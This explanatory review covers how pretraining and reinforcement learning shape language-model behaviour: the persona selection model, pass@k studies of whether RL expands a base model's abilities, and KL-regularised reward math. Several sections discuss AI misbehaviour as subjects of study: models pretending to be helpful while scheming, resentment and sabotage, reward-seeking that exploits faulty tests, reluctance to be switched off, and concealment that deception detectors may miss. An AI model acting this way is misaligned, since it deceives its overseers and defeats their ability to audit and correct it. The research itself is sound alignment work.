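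This account explains why training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, since a person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. It also accounts for some odd behaviour that developers had no reason to reward. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned goal in stories about AI takeover. That opening prompted the model to make up a secret, so the result is better evidence that the model has learned about such characters than that it normally acts like one.

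Studies of the networks' internals support the same conclusion. Researchers have found a direction in tuned models' internal activity that represents the Assistant's identity. This direction already exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Tools that break a base model's activity into interpretable features usually also work on the tuned model. In one study, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the tuned model. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may make their view look stronger than it is, because features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones.

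Marks and colleagues are hopeful about auditing, which here means checking a model for dangerous traits before release. If a model goes wrong, they expect familiar causes such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so auditors will know roughly what to look for. They also expect the network to represent the Assistant's deception much as it represents deception by people in its training data, so auditors could use the many human examples to build a detector. Because the network has to keep track of the character it is playing, the relevant traits may also be active while it runs. They are less sure about written chains of reasoning. These should stay readable if the model treats them as the Assistant's thoughts, but it might treat them only as a computation that helps it produce an answer.

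The persona selection model allows fine-tuning to add to the Assistant as well as select it, so fine-tuning doesn't have to be exact conditioning. But it depends on the Assistant accounting for nearly all of the system's goal-directed behaviour. Marks and colleagues call whether it does the question of exhaustiveness, and leave it open. They describe several possibilities, each with different consequences for an auditor.

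| View | Source of goal-directed behaviour | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the simulated characters; the network is a neutral engine | Yes |
| Router | Partly a simple mechanism that switches between characters | No |
| Unfaithful actor | Another human-like character who plays the Assistant for its own ends | No |
| Narrative | Partly the story in which the network has placed the Assistant | No |
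| Shoggoth | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for inscrutable reasons | No |

A router could arise if developers reward a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch characters when a user is losing interest. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. Of these possibilities, the shoggoth, named after a fictional monster, most directly contradicts the safety argument, because its goals needn't resemble anything in human writing.

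Marks and colleagues offer two main reasons to expect the Assistant to explain most of the model's behaviour. First, fine-tuning may teach the model little that is fundamentally new. Second, a pretrained network can already simulate agents with many kinds of goals, and reusing that machinery should be easier than building another kind through training. They compare this reuse to the way evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs. However, they also note that networks with no pretraining have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, so training can create goal-directed behaviour without personas.

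Their own experiments give mixed evidence. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated a request for a poem about cats as part of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would. That counts against the idea that a hidden agent pursues its own goals in every context. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin flip. If the coin landed heads, the Assistant would get a dice problem, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

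The model was writing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had spread beyond the Assistant. This rules out a pure predictor that has changed only its picture of one character. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or it may be giving some of the Assistant's traits to every character. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier fine-tuning could make their account less complete. They didn't notice it becoming less useful during 2025, when developers scaled up fine-tuning substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression.

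### Which conditional does training select?

Even if fine-tuning is exactly conditioning, developers may not know whether they have selected a helpful AI or one pretending to be helpful. Hubinger and colleagues think this ambiguity remains whatever condition developers want to impose.

Under Bayes' rule, further training of the same kind may not distinguish a helpful AI from a pretender. If both characters are equally likely to produce every approved response, the odds between them never change. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 1% to a helpful AI, 0.1% to a pretender and the rest to characters that would fail the training tasks. Once training has removed the characters that fail, the helpful AI is still ten times as likely as the pretender, but the pretender's probability has risen from 0.1% to about 9% because only these two characters remain.

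Small differences in how often graders approve of the two characters can then have a large effect. An honest assistant will sometimes give an unwelcome answer, so suppose it wins approval 95% of the time and the pretender 99%. A hundred independent approvals would multiply the pretender's odds by about 62 and raise its probability to 86%. If the two rates were reversed, a hundred approvals would nearly eliminate the pretender. Developers therefore need training situations in which the two characters would behave differently and graders can tell which response is better.

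Marks and colleagues suggest judging each training response partly by what it implies about the character who would give it. For example, a developer may want a model to keep its instructions confidential. Training it to reply that it doesn't know the instructions would reward a lie, and could make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. The developer could instead train it to say that it can't share them, which is honest and still keeps them confidential. Marks and colleagues similarly worry that training a model to deny having emotions could teach the network to model the Assistant as having emotions and hiding them.

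The claim that deception has a recognisable internal form is most useful when auditors can't tell two characters apart by their behaviour, because they might still do so by looking inside the network. But Marks and colleagues describe a case where this might fail, in which developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a well-informed character who lies about the Games, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. If it switches, the system conceals information although no character is lying, so a detector for deceptive characters might find nothing.

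### Hostile characters in the training data

The pretrained distribution includes deceivers, and many of the AIs in it are fictional villains. This matters because the network learns early in fine-tuning that the Assistant is an AI. Marks and colleagues report that assistants at that stage sometimes express a desire to take over the world in order to make paperclips.

Ordinary human characters can also cause trouble. People generally resent forced labour, so a network that models the Assistant as human-like might also model it as resenting its developer, and perhaps sabotaging its work. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does. They argue that training the Assistant to deny having moral status could backfire if the network infers that the Assistant believes otherwise and has been made to lie.

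Their main remedy is to add stories and other descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the training data. They cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, which found that more descriptions of benign AI behaviour in the pretraining data led to a better-behaved assistant after fine-tuning, while more descriptions of malign behaviour had the opposite effect. This supports the idea that pretraining shapes the tuned model, and it also means that the protection depends on what the data contain.

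Some of the traits developers want are rare in human writing. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being turned off or modified and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. Most people, and most characters based on them, would object to being switched off. A familiar character may be less safe here than an unfamiliar one, and developers have to supply examples of the unfamiliar one themselves. Marks and colleagues see the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude partly as an attempt to do this.

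### Text predictors or reinforcement-learning models?

This argument assumes that pretraining still largely determines how a model behaves. In a 2026 forum discussion, one participant suggested that frontier models were better described as reinforcement-learning models initialised with a text predictor, and that calling them text predictors with some post-training had become misleading. Pretraining supplied useful concepts, the participant argued, but reinforcement learning mattered more and more. On this view, there was no reason for ability in mathematics or coding to stop at the level of the best humans, just as self-play had taken AlphaGo past human players.

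Others replied that reinforcement learning has less influence than its share of computing power suggests. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but one participant guessed that in reinforcement learning it typically generates about a thousand tokens before it gets a score. By that count, the two would have equal influence only if reinforcement learning took up 99.9% of training, though the participant thought the true threshold was probably lower. Another objected that each score still adjusts the probability of every token in the response, so counting scores may understate how much the model learns from them.

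The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes the comparison in bits of information. GPT-3 had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so specifying one chosen at random takes 15.6 bits. A pass/fail check on a response provides at most one bit, sometimes after thousands or even millions of tokens. Most tokens in real text are fairly predictable, so they carry much less than 15.6 bits, but the gap is still very large.

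Byrnes used this argument to estimate that if reinforcement learning took half of all training compute, it might still supply only 0.01% of the information. He also compared how far each stage moves a model toward success at a task. In his made-up example, pretraining raises the chance of success from almost nothing to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. By this measure, pretraining contributes 322 bits and reinforcement learning only 10, though he stresses that those 10 bits make a huge practical difference.

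A commenter objected that bits are a poor measure of what matters for safety. Pretraining fills a model with facts that have almost nothing to do with its goals, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while a goal may take very little information to specify. The film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues supports this objection, since a divergence of less than 5 bits was enough to make the model give one response almost every time. A reply noted that pretraining also teaches patterns that resemble goals. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat could, if given tools, act on the same prediction.

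People also disagree about what can be learned from a model's written reasoning. The forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* (2026) notes that this reasoning can become less readable under heavy reinforcement learning. It concludes that weak training may look like a choice between personas but that this description fails completely under strong training, and it asks where the change happens. Byrnes is more impressed by how readable the reasoning still is, because reward usually depends only on the answer. Nothing in reinforcement learning directly keeps the reasoning in ordinary language, so a model transformed by such training might write what looked like random tokens. A commenter answered that mathematicians also explain new ideas in familiar words, so readable text doesn't show that the thinking behind it is familiar.

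Byrnes thinks models get some niceness from imitation and that reinforcement learning dilutes it at an unknown rate, so he doesn't treat the dominance of pretraining as a guarantee of safety. If a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning already causes obvious misbehaviour, he considers that a bad sign for models that will get much more of it.

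## Behaviour within pretrained support: what it means and how far it holds

A common reassurance about fine-tuning is that a tuned model does nothing its base model couldn't already do. This claim is informative only if it concerns how likely the base model was to produce a given behaviour, because taken literally it is true of every language model and every behaviour, including dangerous ones. Researchers have measured these likelihoods mainly for solutions to mathematics and coding problems.

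### Exact support excludes nothing

A model's exact support is the set of responses to which it gives any probability above zero. It excludes almost nothing because of the softmax, the function that turns a language model's score $z_i$ for each possible next token into a probability:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, so apart from rounding errors every token, and therefore every response, has a nonzero probability. A model that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would still give any particular 100-token response a probability of $10^{-500}$. The exact support of every base model therefore includes correct proofs, death threats and pages of random punctuation.

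Some statements of the sharpening view rely on this empty condition. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as concentrating a model's outputs on likely sequences that had nonzero probability under the pretrained distribution. Every sequence meets the nonzero-probability condition, though whether the sequences were likely can be tested.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash?* that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can't find a solution to which the base model gives zero probability, because RLVR trains the model only on responses it samples. With unlimited samples, the tuned model therefore can't solve more problems than the base model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax makes true zeros rare. If there were none, both models would eventually solve every problem that has a solution short enough for them to output.

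Sampling software can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. With top-p 0.95, a common setting, it draws each token only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. This rules out many responses, but changing the setting makes them possible again.

### Effective support depends on a budget

A more useful notion is effective support, the set of responses probable enough to turn up in a stated number of samples. If a response has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $k$ independent samples is

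$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A response with a probability of one in a million has about a 63% chance of appearing in a million samples. The chance rises to 95% with three million samples and falls to 0.1% with a thousand. Whether the response belongs to the effective support therefore depends on how many samples we draw and how high a chance we require.

If a response never appears in our samples, we can only put an upper bound on its probability. If 8,192 samples contain no correct solution, we can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below about one in 2,700, but it could be one in ten thousand or one in ten billion. In the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, so the quotation was outside the model's effective support at that budget, though still inside its exact support.

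The number of responses drawn also varies from one setting to another. A safety tester who draws 10,000 responses has a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour, while a service that answers a billion similar requests would show it about a thousand times. Training has its own limit, set by how many responses it samples for each prompt.

### What pass@k measures

Most experiments on effective support use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses passes an automatic check. To reduce noise, researchers usually draw a larger number of samples, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

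$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

for each problem. This is the chance that a random choice of $k$ of the $n$ samples includes a correct one. With 2 correct responses out of 10, for example, pass@3 is 53%.

Reinforcement learning often produces a model that beats its base model on pass@1 but ties or trails it at larger $k$. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 1%. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.01%, so average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%. But the base model has the higher average from 11 samples onward. With 256 samples, it almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, for an average of 96%. The tuned model has only a 2.5% chance on the second problem and averages 51%.

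When the curves cross like this, training has made some correct solutions less likely. Researchers have to compare the two models problem by problem to find out whether the base model could solve everything the tuned model can, because the curves could also cross if the tuned model had gained five problems and lost ten. The tuned model may still be able to solve the problems it seems to have lost. In the example, it would have a 63% chance of solving the second problem at least once in 10,000 samples.

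Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to guess.

### Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR, on mathematics, code and questions about images. They gave both versions the same prompt, with no worked examples, and drew up to 1,024 samples per problem. The tuned models led with few samples, but the base models generally overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base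 model led its tuned version by about 9 points at 128 samples.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and measured it at several points during training. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
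| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

At 150 steps, the two models were nearly tied at large $k$. Yue and colleagues trained models with six algorithms, and all six slightly beat the base model on MATH500 at 256 samples. The loss became clear only with longer training. By step 450, the model had gained 18 points on Omni-MATH at one sample but lost 5 at 256.

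A problem-by-problem comparison gives better evidence that the solutions came from the base model's effective support. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a tuned version solved 19, all among those 23. On part of a coding test, the tuned model lost four problems that its starting model had solved and gained one. That starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so it wasn't strictly a base model.

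To check for lucky guesses, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model rarely solved, 24 had at least one response with valid reasoning. For AIME, they removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems, and five of the six they could judge had a valid solution. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to explain most of the base model's successes.

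The tuned model's less random outputs explain only a small part of why it fell behind. Raising its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's narrowed the gap slightly. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same and reduced pass@128 to well below that of the unpenalised run.

The main challenge to this view came from ProRL, a method for unusually long reinforcement learning that Liu and colleagues published in 2025. It combines a KL penalty with periodic resets of the reference model, so that training can keep exploring. Liu and colleagues argued that RLVR seems to add little only in fields where the base model is already well trained, and that it can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere.

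Wu and colleagues tested ProRL models with larger budgets of 1,024 to 16,384 samples per problem. They included the logic puzzles and games on which Liu and colleagues had reported that the starting model struggled. They also standardized answer formats before grading, so that the starting model wouldn't fail for writing a fraction in the wrong notation. For the second version of ProRL, both models solved 2,388 problems at least once and neither solved 793. The tuned model alone solved another 48, and the starting model alone solved 175.

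Some of these gains and losses must be luck. If both models solve a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, an experiment with 8,192 samples has a 23% chance of recording a gain and the same chance of a loss. But luck should produce roughly as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why losses outnumbered gains by more than three to one. ProRL raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 54.5% to 65.4%, and most of the improvement seems to have come from solving reachable problems more reliably.

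Wu and colleagues found the same pattern, with smaller losses, in tuned models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. In a model with 1 billion parameters, gains and losses were closer to equal, with 83 gains and 104 losses at 256 samples.

They also offer a proof that reinforcement learning can't enlarge effective support, which is hard to reconcile with the 48 gains in their data. The proof assumes that rewarding one response doesn't raise the probability of correct responses that training never sampled. But a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one problem can make correct responses to another more likely.

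Supervised fine-tuning on solutions from another source behaves differently from reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning stayed well above its base model at every $k$ they tested. Wu and colleagues used each method to train a copy of the same model on the same problems. On Minerva, supervised fine-tuning gained 28 problems and lost 18, while reinforcement learning gained 12 and lost 34. Anyone arguing that fine-tuning stays within the base model's reach therefore has to specify the kind of fine-tuning.

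### Replacing the reward with the base model's own probabilities

"Sharpening" can also mean something narrower than moving probability toward responses the base model could already produce. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use it for increasing the weight of responses that the base model already considers likely, whatever their reward. They raise each response's probability to a power and rescale:

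$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_y p(y)^\alpha}.$$

In the earlier four-response example, the base probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With $\alpha = 4$, the value Karan and Du use, response A rises from 50% to 93%, and D falls from 12.5% to 0.4%. If only D earns the reward, this kind of sharpening makes the model worse, whereas reinforcement learning could make D dominant. Comparing the two methods shows how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning depends on the reward.

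Lowering the sampling temperature does something similar one token at a time, but it doesn't account for how likely the continuations are. Karan and Du instead generate some text, cut it at a random point and write a new continuation. They keep or reject the new version based on its probability under the base model, then repeat. This uses no reward or training, but generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

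With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampler raised accuracy on MATH500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% for a version trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems. On a coding test outside that training, the sampler scored 57.3% and the trained model 53.7%. The sampler also kept the base model's performance at large $k$. But lowering the temperature alone raised the MATH500 score to 69.0%, so the sampler added only 5.8 points beyond that. *Power-SMC* later matched or beat the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, and ran 7 to 40 times faster.

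Later work found that the method does poorly on harder problems. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used the same reinforcement-learning code to compare two rewards, one for correct answers and one for responses that were likely under the starting model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B started at 58.3% accuracy on MATH500. Rewarding likelihood raised this to 63.5% at best, but accuracy fell to 19.6% with further training. Rewarding correct answers gave a stable 66.9%.

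The collapse happens because a model trained hard enough to maximise likelihood learns to stop early. Every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short responses tend to be more likely than long ones. When Mittal and colleagues fixed the length of responses during training, the final score was 60.0%. Sampling methods are less affected because they optimise less thoroughly.

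On an easy test like MATH500, searching for likely responses can do as well as training on correct answers. On recent competition problems, Mittal and colleagues found that this search did worse than ordinary sampling from a 4-billion-parameter model. Rewarding correct answers raised both pass@1 and pass@k on those problems. These results are strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. They don't show that the new solutions were outside the starting model's effective support, since rewards can also make a rare answer more common.

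In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where the reward makes a difference. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. Karan and Du's sampler gave no consistent improvement on these problems and nearly doubled the share of responses that ended without an answer.

Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write, but substituted the tuned model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions. This raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the tuned model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain on its own. When they kept that opening but inserted the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed, pass@1 was only 14.7%, so the tuned model's choice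 of tokens mattered.

The base model could evidently carry out most of the work in a good solution, but it rarely made the right series of choices. At 256 samples, the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems and the tuned model 61.4%, which suggests that tuning removed some useful variety along with the bad choices. The mixed system had to run both models at every step, so it helped locate the gain but was not a way to save compute by avoiding training.

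### Component skills and whole solutions

A model can be capable of every step in a solution and still have almost no chance of producing the whole solution. Suppose a problem requires ten decisions in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. Each correct decision is well within the model's effective support, but the model gets all ten right only about once in ten billion attempts, so the full solution is far outside it. If training raises each rate to 90%, the model solves the problem 35% of the time.

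Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how we define the term, but the practical difference is very large. Sampling the base model would never have revealed the complete solution, though it would have revealed each part to someone who knew to look for it.

Wu and colleagues explain many of their 48 gains this way. Several came from puzzles made of small, repeated operations, such as colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours. The starting model could handle the individual operations but seldom combined them correctly. In other tasks it had failed partly because it didn't follow the required answer format. They conclude that none of the solutions found through training were truly absent from the base distribution. Since no solution is truly absent from that distribution, the more informative result is that training made some combinations reachable that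 had not appeared in thousands of samples.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested combinations of known skills. One operation rotates a five-digit string to the left, so 12345 becomes 23451. Another adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0, so 23451 becomes 53451. Each test problem required a mixture of two to four operations. Qu trained three small models until they performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, then sampled 64 responses to each of 150 mixed problems. None of the models solved any of the problems.

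Qu then applied the same reinforcement learning to all three models, rewarding only completely correct solutions. Two models still solved nothing, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached a pass@1 of 48%. Before reinforcement learning, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, according to its training logs. If each of those prompts yielded a single success, about one in 21,000 samples was correct. The model had solved none of the test problems at that stage, but its rare successes on the training prompts gave reinforcement learning some correct solutions to reward.

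The other models improved once they had seen some worked combinations. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results were as follows.

| Worked combinations seen first | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

With 100 examples, reinforcement learning increased both measures and produced expansion, since the model solved problems it had previously failed in all 64 samples. With 300 examples, the model could already solve most problems, and the same algorithm mainly made it more reliable, which is close to pure sharpening.

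Having the component skills was therefore not enough for reinforcement learning to combine them. Testing components separately can also mislead. Some checkpoints learned the second operation only from worked combinations. They almost always failed to perform it alone, but sometimes used it correctly within a full solution. Qu's tasks are artificial and the models are tiny. In ordinary mathematics, the component skills are much harder to identify, let alone measure in full.

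### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

The starting point also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saving copies along the way. They trained some copies with reinforcement learning alone and others with supervised fine-tuning first. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning alone raised pass@1 on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially.

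When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already trained the model on solutions to the same questions, leaving little to discover through reinforcement learning. They conclude that the sharpening others have reported results largely from the earlier fine-tuning.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also found base models catching up when reinforcement learning started directly from a pretrained model. Their base models had far more pretraining, so they may have been able to produce more correct solutions from the start. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 samples, while many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found came at higher sample counts.

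Whether a result looks like expansion or sharpening can depend on the sampling budget, the number of samples drawn per problem. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in 32 samples rises from 3% to 97%, which looks like a large expansion. In 8,192 samples, both models are almost certain to succeed at least once, so the same change looks like sharpening. Both descriptions are correct, but neither means much without the sampling budget.

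Early reinforcement learning also had limits. Some runs that started after 4 to 10 billion tokens of pretraining failed to improve, depending on the random seed. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning did less well than supervised fine-tuning until pretraining included an extra 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning. Adding this text produced larger gains from reinforcement learning than making the model four times bigger. Even where training expanded what the model could do, the pretraining data strongly affected by how much.

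### Dispositions and frontier systems

Evidence from small open models working on mathematics and code suggests that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. In these experiments, the model also loses some rare solutions and occasionally combines familiar skills into solutions that don't appear in thousands of samples from the starting model. It is much less clear how this applies to the traits that matter for safety, such as honesty or a willingness to deceive.

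When an automatic check can recognise a correct answer, one success in a thousand attempts shows that the model can reach a solution. One response can't establish a disposition, because a disposition is a pattern of behaviour across many situations. One lie in a thousand responses shows only that the model can write a lie, which is expected because human writing contains many. To learn about the model's disposition to lie, we'd need to know how often it lies, in what circumstances, and whether the lies serve a common purpose.

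The difference between parts and wholes may matter even more when the parts are conversations. Suppose a base model acts on a hidden hostile motive in 1% of conversations. Each such conversation is well within its effective support. But if conversations are independent, the chance that the model acts this way in a hundred in a row is $10^{-200}$. For a tuned model that acts this way 99% of the time, the chance is 37%. Training would have made the model consistently hostile without adding any new kind of conversation. The same arithmetic applies to training that makes a model consistently honest.

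These findings may not hold for frontier systems. The largest model in these experiments had 32 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 10 billion. Commercial developers also use far more reinforcement learning than these teams did, often in long tasks where the model acts, sees what happens and tries again. Yue and colleagues left open whether training on a larger scale would eventually let a model solve problems its base model can't, and suggested that such interaction might help. Larger base models can presumably reach more solutions already, which could leave fewer for training to discover, but they also have more component skills for training to combine. Settling the matter would require sampling heavily from a frontier model before and after reinforcement learning, and developers of closed models seldom release the earlier version.

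## When concentration lets the reward override the prior

Someone can accept that fine-tuning only reweights a base model's responses and still expect the tuned model to behave very differently. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training concentrates probability strongly on high-reward responses.
2. Under strong concentration, differences in reward outweigh differences in prior probability.
3. Therefore, the reward selects the behaviour that survives, even if the base model rarely produced it.

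The formula for the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning implies that the reward overrides the prior under strong concentration. Anyone who relies on that formula for reassurance also has to accept this consequence. The evidence is mixed on whether training concentrates that strongly in practice.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to a model's motives. It starts from cognitive patterns, computations inside a network that influence what the network does. One pattern might make a robot grab rubbish when it sees some nearby. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that led to it, and the pattern gains influence. Mallen and Shlegeris call a pattern fit if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They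 use "motivation" only to predict behaviour and don't claim that the network contains anything like a desire.

Their main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Several motives would lead to the highest-scoring behaviour. The agent might seek reward for its own sake. It might be a schemer, which has some long-term goal and seeks reward so that developers will deploy it and give it a chance to gain power. Or it might have a mixture of narrower drives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the same behaviour.

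The motive the developers intended may not be among those that earn the most reward. If one of the tests is wrong, an agent that does what its developers want will fail it, while an agent that seeks reward will pass, so training will select against the intended motive.

Mallen and Shlegeris allow that the motive selection favours most may not be the one a model ends up with, because implicit priors also matter. These priors are everything apart from selection that makes some motives more likely than others. Much of current models' behaviour still comes from pretraining, and many models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore advise treating a prediction as a sample from the posterior, rather than choosing the motive that training favoured most.

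Suppose the intended motive has a prior probability of 90%, reward-seeking has 1%, and training eliminates everything else. If training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking over the intended motive by 20, the intended motive is still 4.5 times as likely. If training pushes twice as hard, the multiplier is squared to 400, and reward-seeking becomes 4.4 times as likely. Which motive is more likely therefore depends on how hard training pushes, and the formula for the optimum makes this dependence precise.

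### Prior odds against reward

At the optimum, the probability of a response $x$ is $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$. For two responses A and B, dividing one probability by the other removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = \frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)} \cdot e^{(r(B)-r(A))/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(A)} + \frac{r(B)-r(A)}{\beta}.$$

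The log posterior odds are therefore the log prior odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$. The base model fixes the prior odds, but if the two rewards differ, the magnitude of the reward term grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, so it eventually outweighs the prior term.

Suppose A is an ordinary response with a reward of 0 and nearly all the prior probability. B has a reward of 1 and a prior probability of one in a million.

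| $\beta$ | Factor multiplying B's odds | B's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0003% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.072 | 1 million | 50% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% |

The reward term cancels the prior odds when $1/\beta = \ln(10^6) = 13.8$, or $\beta = 0.072$. The training objective gives the same threshold. Moving all the probability from A to B raises the reward by 1 and the penalty by $13.8\beta$, so it improves the objective only when $\beta$ is below 0.072.

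Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises B's frequency from about one in 46 samples to nearly all of them. A very low prior gives little protection because the crossover depends on the logarithm of the prior. If B's prior probability had been one in a trillion, a million times lower, the crossover would only have fallen to $\beta = 0.036$, half the earlier value.

Every row of the table is an exact Bayesian posterior with the same support as the prior, so A's probability never falls to zero and B was possible from the start. Knowing that training is Bayesian and adds no new responses isn't enough to predict whether B will stay negligible or dominate, because that also depends on the reward gap and $\beta$.

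With pass-or-fail rewards, the formula can also give the $\beta$ needed for a chosen pass rate. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} - \log\frac{A_1}{1-A_1},$$

where $A_1$ is the base model's pass rate and $\mu$ is the target. To reach 90%, a base model that passes 10% of the time needs a $\beta$ of about 0.23, and one that passes half the time needs 0.45. On a prompt where the base model passes only once in a million attempts, a $\beta$ of 0.23 would leave the pass rate below one in ten thousand. A single training run can therefore override the prior on some prompts and barely move it on others.

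### When the prior only breaks ties

*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the highest-reward responses within the reference model's support. That support excludes almost nothing. If one response has the highest reward, it ends up with all the probability. The prior matters only if several responses tie, in which case they share the probability in the same proportions as in the base model.

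Pass-or-fail rewards produce many ties, because every response that passes gets the same score. Dymetman shows that the limit is then the base model conditioned on passing, which is closer to the base model than any other distribution that always passes.

Breaking ties can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose 1% of a base model's responses to a mathematics problem are correct, and 99 in 100 of those explain the reasoning in plain English while the other uses a private shorthand. If the reward depends only on the final answer, every response in the ideal limit is correct, and the odds of plain English over shorthand stay at 99 to 1. Nearly every response is then readable, although the reward did nothing to encourage readability. The reassuring view is right about style in this case, because a familiar feature of human writing survives even the strongest concentration.

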